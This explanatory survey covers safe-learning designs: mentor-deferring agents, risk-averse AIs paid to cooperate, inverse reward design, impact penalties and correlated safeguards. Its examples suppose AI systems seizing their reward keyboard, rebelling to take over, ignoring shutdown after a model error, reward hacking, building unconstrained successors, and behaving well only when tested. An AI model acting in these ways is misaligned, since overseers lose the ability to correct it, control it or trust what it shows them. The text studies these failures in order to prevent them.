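A quantilizer stays close to what people ordinarily do, but it never asks for help. A cautious agent can instead hand control to a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy, in unfamiliar situations. Its baseline is then what a competent person would do, such as keep steering a car on a winding road, rather than doing nothing.

An agent that knows nothing about its world can't learn safely without help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to know which is which, so no method can guarantee a good result. A mentor who knows the right action solves the problem, even if the mentor can't explain why the other one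 is bad.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent with one or more mentors. The agent is *Bayesian*, which means that it considers many possible models of the world, gives each a probability and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. It values a plan at the expected discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth exactly 1. The design works as follows:

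1. In the true world, every reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent also considers worlds that sometimes pay −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose.
2. As the agent keeps receiving rewards between 0 and 1, it becomes confident that its familiar plans will not lead to −L. These rewards are all near the top of the range it thinks possible.
3. A novel plan has no such record. Some world-models fit all the evidence so far and still predict −L from the moment the agent tries the plan. The agent has little to gain from trying it and a great deal to lose.
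4. If even the best available plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action. The agent resumes control when its prediction recovers.
5. At random times, a mentor also takes over for a longer stretch, so the agent can learn from strategies that it would never have tried itself.

The name refers to pay so generous that an employee can't afford to leave.

### A worked example

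Suppose L = 100 and the agent has a familiar plan worth 0.9. A new plan would probably pay 1 at every step, but the agent gives a 2% probability to its leading to −100 forever. The new plan is worth

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−100) = −1.02

so the agent keeps to the familiar plan. If the agent thought the worst possible reward was 0, it would value the new plan at 0.98 and switch. With L = 100, it switches only if it puts the chance of disaster below 0.1/101, or about one in 1,000.

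The mentor doesn't step in here, because the agent still has a plan worth 0.9. If the familiar plan became impossible and every remaining plan carried the same 2% risk, the best predicted value would fall to −1.02, below the threshold, and the mentor would take over. With L = 10, the agent would still prefer the familiar plan when it was available, but without it, the agent wouldn't call the mentor until the risk reached about 18%.

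### Doing as well as the best mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen's first main theorem concerns regret, measured against the best mentor instead of the best possible policy. At step t, let M(t) be the true value of handing over to the best mentor for good, and let A(t) be the true value of letting the agent continue. For any ε > 0, let N(T) be the expected number of steps, out of the first T, on which M(t) − A(t) is at least ε. Then

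N(T) / T^(2/3 + ε) → 0 as T → ∞

Over time, the share of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor shrinks toward zero. This comparison excludes mentors that the agent almost never samples. The best mentor can change from step to step, so an agent that learns from a surgeon and a diagnostician has to do about as well as whichever is better at each step.

The theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. How quickly the guarantee takes effect depends on w, the probability the agent gave that world at the start. For a single mentor, the largest term in the bound on the total squared shortfall is

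4(L + 2)² × ln(1/w) × T^(2/3)

A squared shortfall can't exceed 1 at any step, so the bound is informative only when it is below T. With L = 100 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which would suit a world that a 100-bit program can describe, the bound becomes informative only after more than 10¹⁹ steps. The agent might learn much faster in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### How often the mentor is needed

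The agent starts a random mentor session at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the session lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. Sessions therefore become rarer but slowly grow longer. For γ = 0.99, this schedule gives:

| Step | Chance of starting a session | Length of session | Mentor's share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
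| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

A human mentor could not keep up with a fast system, so most of the mentoring would have to come from AI policies that people already trust. Ebtekar and Cohen allow for such mentors.

The table leaves out the steps where the mentor takes over for safety. The expected number of these steps is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), however long the agent runs. With the same values as before, this bound is about 690,000 steps.

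### Leaving unprecedented events to the mentors

The safety theorem covers any kind of event E that a computer program can recognize from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C such that, if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the optimizing policy never brings about E until a mentor has done so.

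The proof uses a *universal prior*, which gives some probability to every computable world and more to those with shorter programs. For any E that hasn't happened yet, one of these worlds behaves exactly like the true one until E occurs, then gives a reward of −L forever. No past observation is evidence against it, and its program is longer than the true world's by only about the length needed to describe E. If E is simple and L is large, this possibility is enough to lower the predicted value after E to −1 or less. The optimizing policy acts only when some action is worth more than −1, so it chooses something other than E.

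The designers don't need to list the events they fear or know which ones are bad, so the method is attractive when values are uncertain. For the same reason, the agent also avoids new events that are harmless or beneficial.

One precedent may not be enough to let the agent cause E itself. The optimizing policy can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² is greater than L × 2^(−K(E) − C). If the right-hand side is 100, the first nine occurrences must all come from mentors.

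More protection slows the guaranteed learning. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L. Doubling L roughly quadruples the main term in the regret bound, so the agent needs about 64 times as many steps to guarantee the same average regret.

### Where the guarantees stop

The theorem protects only against events that the mentors avoid. If mentors have often drained marshes and the rewards stayed high, the agent may drain marshes too. A quantilizer has the same weakness with harms that are common in its base distribution. Complicated harms can also fall outside the theorem, because no practical L would cover them.

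The mentors have to remain safe when they take over in situations the agent's actions have led to, which may be unlike any they have faced before. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study how feasible this is. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The theorem's guarantee would cover this only if a sufficiently short program could recognize the act of building such a successor.

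Nobody can run the agent as defined, because its universal prior is uncomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it, but they report no experiments.

The regret theorem has another gap, because it compares the agent with its mentors from wherever the agent has ended up. Plaut and colleagues criticize earlier guarantees of this kind for treating an agent that has entered Hell as successful because no policy could do better from there. In the Golden Handcuffs design, only the safety theorem guards against entering Hell.

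Plaut and colleagues instead compare an agent and a mentor that start in the same state and then act independently. Before taking an action, their agent asks for help if the mentor has not recommended that action in a sufficiently similar situation. This approach assumes that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. Under this and some standard assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that the average regret per step and the rate of queries both approach zero, even when some errors are irreversible.

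The number of queries grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 queries for n = 1 and about 534,000 for n = 10. Safe learning is therefore possible in principle, but a mentor might have to make most of the decisions for a long time.

### The forerunner and its worst-case rule

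The Golden Handcuffs agent simplifies a design from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). That earlier agent selects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models.

Suppose the agent in the worked example has just two models, with probabilities of 98% and 2%, and the worst possible reward is 0. At β = 0.95, it ignores the 2% model, which predicts the disaster, and tries the new plan. At β = 0.99, it includes that model, values the new plan at 0 and keeps to the familiar one. The worst-case rule either ignores a small risk or treats it as certain, whereas the newer agent weighs the risk by its probability.

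The older agent decides when to defer by sampling a world-model and a model of its mentor according to their probabilities. It hands over control if the mentor's value in the sampled world would exceed the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring approaches zero, but they did not establish how fast.

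The safety theorem limits the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E to (1 − β)/w_E, where w_E is the initial probability of the world that turns bad when E happens. If w_E is one in a million, keeping this risk to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. The newer paper adds a rate of learning, allows several mentors and removes the safety bound's dependence on how complex the true world is.

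Cohen and Hutter also considered an agent whose operators judge its work and type in a number as its reward. The agent is unsure whether the reward represents their satisfaction or is simply whatever number someone types. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out. A sufficiently pessimistic agent wouldn't try, because if the reward does represent satisfaction, seizing the keyboard would make the operators unhappy and the reward low. It would go on satisfying them without learning which hypothesis was true. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument. If it holds, the agent's caution keeps it from learning something about its reward, but only something it would have learned through an experiment its operators would not want.

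### Can the agent surpass its mentor?

Neither regret theorem sets an upper limit on the agent's performance, and Cohen and Hutter give a simple case in which their agent does better than its mentor. The mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. The reward is 1 for heads and ½ for tails, so the mentor averages 0.75. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

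Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains in complex environments, though they have not tested this. A 99% pessimistic agent should be able to exploit a pattern once it is 99% sure the pattern is real, and they suspect people miss many such patterns.

With a large L, the Golden Handcuffs agent has less room to improve. A result far beyond the mentors' reach may itself be a simple, unprecedented event, and the safety theorem rules out such events, good or bad. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show they are safe. That doesn't help when no mentor has the necessary experience, as can happen in research.

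According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy (2019) found that an agent can reach optimal reward with an imperfect mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The result applies when the world has a finite number of states and the agent has a finite number of hypotheses about it.

### Risk aversion about resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes a different form of caution. They would train AIs to value each additional unit of money or computing power less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Their running example uses the utility function

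u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars.

The aim is to make it cheap to buy cooperation from an AI whose values turned out wrong. Suppose such an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe, and that there is a 51% chance people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. If its utility from x dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01x), which never exceeds 1, rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. With the same odds, a risk-neutral AI would demand about 98% of the universe.

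The risk-averse AI resembles the Golden Handcuffs agent in that both have little more to gain. But the Golden Handcuffs agent is risk-neutral about reward, and it is cautious because of what it believes might follow a novel event. The risk-averse AI is cautious about its resources even when it knows all the odds.

This kind of risk aversion limits how much an AI gambles, not how much it changes the world. If someone offers the AI a guaranteed $100 to drain a marsh, the AI risks nothing of its own by accepting. A Golden Handcuffs agent with a large enough L, however, would refuse until a mentor had drained a marsh.

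Risk aversion can favor large changes that make the future more predictable. An AI that cares about paperclips as well as its wages might want to take over so that it could control how many paperclips the world makes. Forethought argues that slightly higher pay would outweigh this motive. Forethought also warns that an AI that cares only about human welfare, and is risk-averse about it, might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something worse. It therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximization.

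The deal works only while the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion, so it offers no protection against an AI that is nearly certain to win. Too much risk aversion is also a problem. An AI with a much steeper utility function would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

While the deal holds, it can help people correct an AI's values. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs to reveal their real goals and to do safety research. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that preventing early rebellions would also remove the warnings they provide. The reply was that an AI that proves its misalignment for payment gives a similar warning without the damage.

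In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can produce this trait. They trained language models on low-stakes gambles and tested them on astronomically large ones. Training on worked examples raised the rate at which the models chose the safe, cooperative option from 2.45% to about 65%. About a third of the choices were still wrong, and the gambles were hypothetical.

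Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained models to match a written description of a risk-averse character. They then changed the format of the test, for example by having the model act through a software tool. With the best version of this training, the two Qwen models made the desired choice at least 90% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the original test format. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. Character training also made all four models favor immediate reward more, which the researchers hadn't intended.

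Some leading models are already mildly risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures the risk premium, the share of a gamble's expected value that a model would give up for certainty. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium rises from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million. An AI with Forethought's example utility function would value a 50% chance of $10 million at about $69, a premium of almost 100%.

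## A robot that treats its reward function as evidence

An impact penalty, a quantilizer and a mentor all limit what an agent does with a proxy reward that may be wrong. *Inverse reward design* (IRD) instead has the agent treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward. The agent assumes that a fallible person wrote the proxy with particular situations in mind, and it infers which true rewards could have led that person to write it. If the agent can tell where the proxy is unreliable, it can be careful there and may not need a separate impact penalty.

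### From the written reward to the true one

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt on its way to a target. She writes a reward that sends the robot there quickly and keeps it off the grass where possible. She doesn't think of lava, so the robot may drive through it if it takes her reward literally.

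The method rests on one assumption about Alice. She is more likely to write a given proxy if, in the environment she has in mind, it leads to behavior that she really wants. Let w̃ be the proxy she wrote and w a candidate for the true reward, each a list of weights for features such as grass and dirt. Let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature that the robot encounters when it optimizes w̃ in the training environment. Then

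P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

The product w·φ̃ is the true reward that the robot would earn in training if w were correct, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. Without it, a candidate that gives a high reward to everything would look like a good explanation of whatever she wrote.

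The training environment contains no lava, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z. The agent therefore learns nothing about lava and keeps its prior beliefs, even if the written reward gives lava a weight of zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to conversation, where a listener who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said so. The agent can't draw a similar conclusion from Alice's silence about lava, because a penalty for lava would have changed nothing on the map she had in mind.

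*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the agent making this inference knows the training environment, the proxies the designer could choose from, and how a robot would act on each. Computing Z also requires solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z, either with a sample of proxies or by treating the proxy as if Alice had given β demonstrations of good behavior in training.

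### Uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious

Suppose the agent thinks the true weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. A short route crosses one square of lava and earns 5 on its other squares, while a detour around the lava earns 4. The average weight on lava is 0, so an agent that maximizes expected reward takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing expected reward is the same as planning with the average of the candidate rewards, which ignores the uncertainty. The assistant in the delayed specification game also plans with the average when no answer will ever come.

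They therefore have the agent plan for the worst case among a sample of candidate reward functions. It now values the short route at 5 − 10 = −5 and takes the detour. But it would also avoid a pot of gold that Alice had not thought of, because it would be just as uncertain about the gold's value.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point. For example, one candidate reward might give a road 10 and a field 1, while another gives the road 4 and the field 5. The worst cases are 4 for the road and 1 for the field, so the agent takes the road. If both rewards are instead measured relative to the field, the road is worth +9 or −1 and the field is worth 0, so the agent takes the field, even though the difference between road and field is the same as before under each reward.

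Choosing the baseline for an impact penalty poses a similar problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the robot's starting state, its average behavior in training, and the rewards available on other routes. When the starting state is the baseline, the robot tends to stay where it is if its estimates vary widely. Average training behavior worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

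They also found that the agent did substantially better when it took the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole route. At each step, only one sampled candidate has to penalize the terrain in front of the agent, whereas for a whole route a single candidate has to penalize every dangerous kind of terrain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more generally as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the candidates.

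### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often the robot entered lava.

In two simple versions, the robot could identify each kind of terrain directly. One tested for side effects by including lava that the proxy didn't penalize. The other tested for reward hacking, using two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that took the proxy literally could head for the lava, while the IRD robot preferred a target on which both sensors agreed.

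In two harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and had no category for lava. The intended proxy was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer either fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three safe terrains or trained a classifier to recognize those terrains and attached the rewards to its labels.

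The IRD robot reliably avoided lava in the simple versions, and the results were similar with the raw numbers. Every method did much worse with the classifier, which had to assign each lava square to one of the three categories it knew. There was a good chance that it would label at least one lava square a target. The IRD robot reasoned from these labels, which didn't show which squares were lava.

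The method also requires the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue color values, probably no linear reward over those values would match what Alice wanted. The experiment assumed a simple pattern of design errors, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left tests with human designers for future work.

### Evidence in the state of the world

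People also leave evidence of their preferences in the places where they live. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a room with a vase in the middle. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and half of the equally short routes go over the vase. If she didn't care about vases, the chance of it still being intact would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If she did care, it would almost certainly be intact. An agent that started with even odds would now be nearly sure that she cares.

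Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, applies this reasoning to a whole reward function. It infers the reward that best explains the present state, given the histories that could have led to that state. The robot then optimizes a weighted sum of this inferred reward and its task reward. The robot must already know how the world works and which features might matter.

Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with three alternatives: a robot that had only the task reward, an impact penalty on any change in the features of the starting state, and relative reachability, an impact penalty on the loss of reachable states.

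| What the robot should do | Task reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Learned preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around a vase | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Leave a moving toy train alone | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Collect apples without being told | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Replace a train's battery, as instructed | Pass | Pass if the penalty is small | Pass if the penalty is small | Pass |
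| Replace the battery without being told | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Walk around a vase that Alice never went near | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the second task, the robot penalized for any change broke the train to stop it from moving. In the battery tasks, one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running, so the learner inferred that Alice wanted it to run. Both penalties treated the use of the last battery as a side effect.

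The algorithm failed in the last task because Alice's route had never taken her near the vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence that she cared about it. The algorithm keeps only one best estimate of the reward, and without evidence about the vase it set the vase's weight to about zero, so the robot walked over it. Planning for the worst case across a full set of candidate reward functions, as in IRD, would probably have spared the vase. The robot did spare it when the researchers didn't tell it where Alice had started, because some of the routes it then considered went past the vase.

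The results depend on how long the robot thinks Alice has been there. If it overestimates this, it becomes more certain that she cares about vases, but less certain that she wants apples, since she has collected only two in all that time. The method would also miss preferences that the world satisfies without human effort, such as the preference for oxygen in the atmosphere.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) brings many kinds of evidence into one framework by treating each as a choice from a set of options. Even a simple reward or punishment needs interpretation, because people tend to judge a robot against their expectations. A punishment may mean that the robot did worse than usual rather than that its behavior was bad overall.

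### The case against a separate penalty

These methods suggest that an impact penalty might be redundant. A good value learner tracks what it is uncertain about, so it can be careful with lava and still replace the battery. A penalty that doesn't account for this uncertainty blocks good changes along with bad ones.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions each earn a reward of 100, but one releases 10 kg of poison and the other 50 kg of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per kilogram, the first is worth 100 − 10λ and the second 100 − 50λ. The controller prefers the poisonous reaction for every λ between 0 and 10 and closes the plant above 10, so no value of λ makes it choose the harmless reaction. If the plant could also remove carbon dioxide from the air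 at no cost, a penalty on all changes would discourage this too.

Designers could fix the penalty by specifying which changes are bad, but that requires knowing people's values. Lindner and colleagues describe an impact penalty as a coarse approximation to the part of the true reward that concerns everything outside the task. The penalty works because people have already arranged much of their environment to suit themselves, the same fact that Shah's algorithm uses as evidence. If designers have to learn people's values to make the approximation good, they could give those values to the agent directly.

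### Why rough knowledge may be enough for a penalty

The usual reply is that mistakes in a penalty do less damage than mistakes in a reward. An agent that maximizes a slightly wrong reward looks for the situations where that reward is highest, which may be where it is most wrong. The agent doesn't maximize its auxiliary rewards, so an error in them typically makes the penalty only somewhat too large or too small. In Turner's gridworlds, random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effects. But the agent can still gain from any harmful action whose penalty is too low.

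Marklund and colleagues give a lower bound on how much information a proxy must contain if a highly capable agent is to optimize it safely:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ u)

Here p is the greatest chance that the agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, and v is the lowest acceptable average reward. The number u is the average true reward from optimizing an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that does so with probability u. The factor 1/p appears because the designers must identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can reach one of them.

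If p is one in a million, v is 0.5 and u is 0.001, D is about 4 bits, and the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That would be easy to supply, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. Their theorem assumes that the value of one outcome is informative about no other outcomes, or only about those in a known group of similar ones. Human values are probably more regular than that, so a learner could generalize further than the theorem allows.

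Marklund and colleagues' result on limited capability requires far less information. For any positive number of bits, some proxy containing at most that much information, optimized to the right degree, lets the agent do better than the best policy chosen without any information. The only condition is that the policies tied for best without information don't always turn out equally good. This supports limiting an agent whose values are only roughly right, though the proof doesn't show how to find the right limit. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps learning from people, instead of optimizing a fixed proxy, might avoid catastrophe without losing capability, but they leave this as an open problem.

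### A worked case

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.99 to a hypothesis under which an action is worth +1, and 0.01 to another under which it is worth −50. Doing nothing is worth 0. The expected value of acting is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so a value learner acts. A fixed penalty of 0.67 for acting lowers this to −0.18, so it does nothing. In Turner's gridworlds, 0.67 is the default penalty for an action that reduces all the auxiliary Q-values to zero.

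| Agent | Decision | Result if harmless | Result if harmful | Average by its own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value learner | Acts | +1 | −50 | 0.49 |
| Value learner with penalty | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case planner | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value learner that can get an answer in one period (γ = 0.9) | Waits | +0.9 | 0 | 0.89 |

The penalty prevents a loss of 50 if the second hypothesis is true and gives up a gain of 1 if the first is true. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, 1,000 decisions like this one would include about 990 missed gains and 10 avoided losses, for a net loss of 490. The penalty helps on average only if the real chance of harm is above 1/51, or about 2%, twice the agent's estimate.

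If somebody can tell the agent which hypothesis is true, waiting for the answer can be better than either acting or refusing. The agent would wait if the chance of getting an answer in the next period were above about 11%. In this case, the best safeguard is more value learning.

But the reply in favor of penalties is mainly about agents that are confidently wrong. An agent that is certain the action is harmless sees no reason to wait for an answer. After a penalty of 0.67, it still values the action at 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, so it acts. Stopping it would take a penalty larger than everything it expects to gain. A penalty of 0.67 changes the decision only if the agent puts the chance of harm between about 0.65% and 2%. Below that range the agent acts despite the penalty, and above it the agent would refuse even without one.

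Carey's agent with the sign error shows how large that can be. It expects 28 from the risky action, which really averages −24, and 1 from the safe one. Suppose designers add a penalty for the risky action:

- With no penalty, the average result is about −1.05 when the person gives the best orders. Agents without the error follow the orders and earn 1.5 on average, but the faulty 10% lose an average of 24.
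- With a penalty between 1 and 27, the average falls to −1.5. The penalty stops the agents that work properly from ever choosing the risky action, but it doesn't stop the faulty ones.
- With a penalty above 27, every agent chooses the safe action and the average rises to 1.

A moderate penalty is therefore worse than none in this example. If designers don't know how wrong the agent might be, they can't be sure that a penalty is large enough unless they also limit the reward the agent can expect from its task, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed.

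Lindner and colleagues also suggest having the agent ask its designer for feedback whenever the penalty is high. A confident agent would then ask even when it saw no need to. In the worked case, if the designer answers after one period, the agent gets 0.9 when the action is harmless and avoids the loss when it isn't. The penalty no longer has to outweigh the task reward, but someone must be available to answer.

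### When the two safeguards fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains why a second safeguard may add little. If ten safeguards each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail in the same situations, that chance is still 1 in 10.

The same calculation applies to a value model and an impact penalty. When each misses a given harm with probability 0.1, both miss it with probability 0.01 if their failures are independent and 0.055 if the correlation between them is 0.5. Replacing the correlated penalty with a less reliable but independent one, which misses the harm with probability 0.3, would lower the chance that both miss it from 0.055 to 0.03. Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to research, where they would often favor a method with unusual weaknesses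 over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as other methods.

In Shah's experiments, the value learner could replace the train's battery but failed to protect the distant vase. The relative reachability penalty protected the vase but kept the robot from replacing the battery. A robot that acted only when both safeguards allowed it would spare the vase but still let the train stop. Requiring both to agree prevents more harm, but it also blocks more useful actions. If each wrongly blocks 20% of useful actions, independently of the other, together they block 36%.

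Inverse reward design and an impact penalty are likely to fail together when they share a component. In Lavaland, if a classifier had mistaken lava for the target, a penalty based on the same labels would have been wrong too. A shared model of the world causes a similar problem, because an agent that can't foresee an explosion won't count it as a loss of value or as an impact.

Carey gives a sharper example of a faulty world model. In an earlier proposal for detecting bad models, the agent follows every order for an initial period and then checks how well its model predicted those orders. Suppose a programming error makes the agent treat two different actions as one. It passes the test because its predictions are perfect, but whenever it tries to perform the better action, it performs the worse one. If the better action was to shut down, the agent will ignore every shutdown command from then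 on. A penalty computed with the same list of actions would be the same for both.

A sign error in the value model needn't affect a penalty based on random goals, but it could affect one that draws its auxiliary rewards from the agent's own beliefs, as recommended under the delayed specification game.

Many systems try to detect errors by training several models and checking whether they disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward when the agent's value estimates disagree or when human ratings vary. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests with simulated annotators. It relies on disagreement being high wherever the proxy reward is badly wrong, so it can't detect an error that all the models and raters share.

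Language models provide a likely example. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes such groups of reward models as a practical way to limit overoptimization. It also reports that users tend to prefer long answers and that reward models learn this bias. Reward models trained on the same ratings would probably share it, so their scores would agree even when an answer was too long.

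### Better learners and wrong assumptions

Carey's example belongs to a family of models called *assistance games*, in which a person knows the true reward and an agent learns it by interacting with them. Methods for these games have improved considerably. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that gave effective help in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions.

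Faster learning doesn't help if the true reward is missing from the candidates or the agent misinterprets the evidence. Carey notes that earlier theorems about the benefits of deferring to people assume the agent's beliefs about the person's values are correct, given what it has seen. If the reward function or prior is faulty, more evidence may not correct those beliefs.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will accept shutdown under certain conditions, including that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests shutdown when it isn't needed. A person who pressed the shutdown button by mistake, or because of something the agent hadn't seen, would violate these conditions. They are easier to satisfy in a small game than in ordinary use.

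### What the penalty is for

The redundancy argument is strongest when a penalty temporarily restrains a value learner. For example, an agent might do laundry and wash dishes while it learns what people want, and run a company only once it has much more evidence. Here the penalty and the value model address the same uncertainty, as in the delayed specification game.

Impact measures could also be useful without a value learner. Researchers might use one to restrict an experimental model during training, before they know whether it is safe, though AUP in its usual form doesn't offer this protection. Designers might also want a system that answers questions or performs one narrow task without affecting much else. Such a system wouldn't need to know much about human values, but it may have trouble competing with systems that have no impact limit.

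Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that adding a penalty to the training objective would be enough to control a powerful model, even in these cases. Training selects models that score well on the objective, but such a model may have learned a different goal. For example, it might keep its effects small only when it predicts that somebody will measure them. Hubinger argues that if the danger is a model that doesn't pursue the training objective, adding another term to that objective does little to remove the danger. He grants that the extra term could happen to make a well-behaved model easier for training to find, but he doubts that anyone could know whether it had.

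Hubinger also considers the case where the model does pursue its training objective, but the designers may have written the wrong one. He thinks a penalty could solve this only if it captured nearly everything people care about, and it would then add little to a good objective. This is a version of the redundancy argument, and it sets a high standard. A penalty that prevented some disasters while people corrected the objective would be useful even if it didn't solve the whole problem.

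His objection about training applies equally to a value model. Developers can train a system on rewards that reflect uncertainty, but the system itself may not learn to be uncertain. The objection has less force against an agent that explicitly calculates its penalty before every action, as the planning agents did in Turner's gridworlds. Most current AI systems are neural networks that learn their behavior in training, so their penalty and value model could fail together for this reason too.

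Hubinger sees more promise in using impact measures to inspect a model. He would test whether its method of optimization helps some goals much more than others. For each goal y, researchers would calculate how much the method f improves on doing nothing, then take the standard deviation across goals:

neutrality(f) = standard deviation of [V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op)]

A method that adds 5 to every goal has a standard deviation of 0 across goals. One that adds 10 to half the goals and nothing to the rest has the same average but a standard deviation of 5. The second method would favor whatever is easy to optimize at the expense of people's other values. The measure works poorly for goals nobody can advance, such as building perpetual motion machines, because they make every method look biased. Using it also requires researchers to work out what algorithm the model runs internally, since a deceptive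 model could behave neutrally whenever it detected a test.

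## Software agents with limits on side effects

Many current software agents are language models that act through tools, such as commands for sending email, editing files or making payments. These models don't calculate a reward before each action, so designers can't subtract an impact penalty from it. Instead, developers describe in ordinary language how the agent should treat side effects, and train the model to follow the description. Some researchers also add a numerical limit outside the model, which applies even if the model hasn't learned to follow the description.

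### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and the current version came out on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't cover.

In the Model Spec, only OpenAI can set root-level rules, while users can explicitly override user-level ones. The October version moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regretted this change in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the principle also now includes clearer guidance on authorization and on trade-offs between goals.

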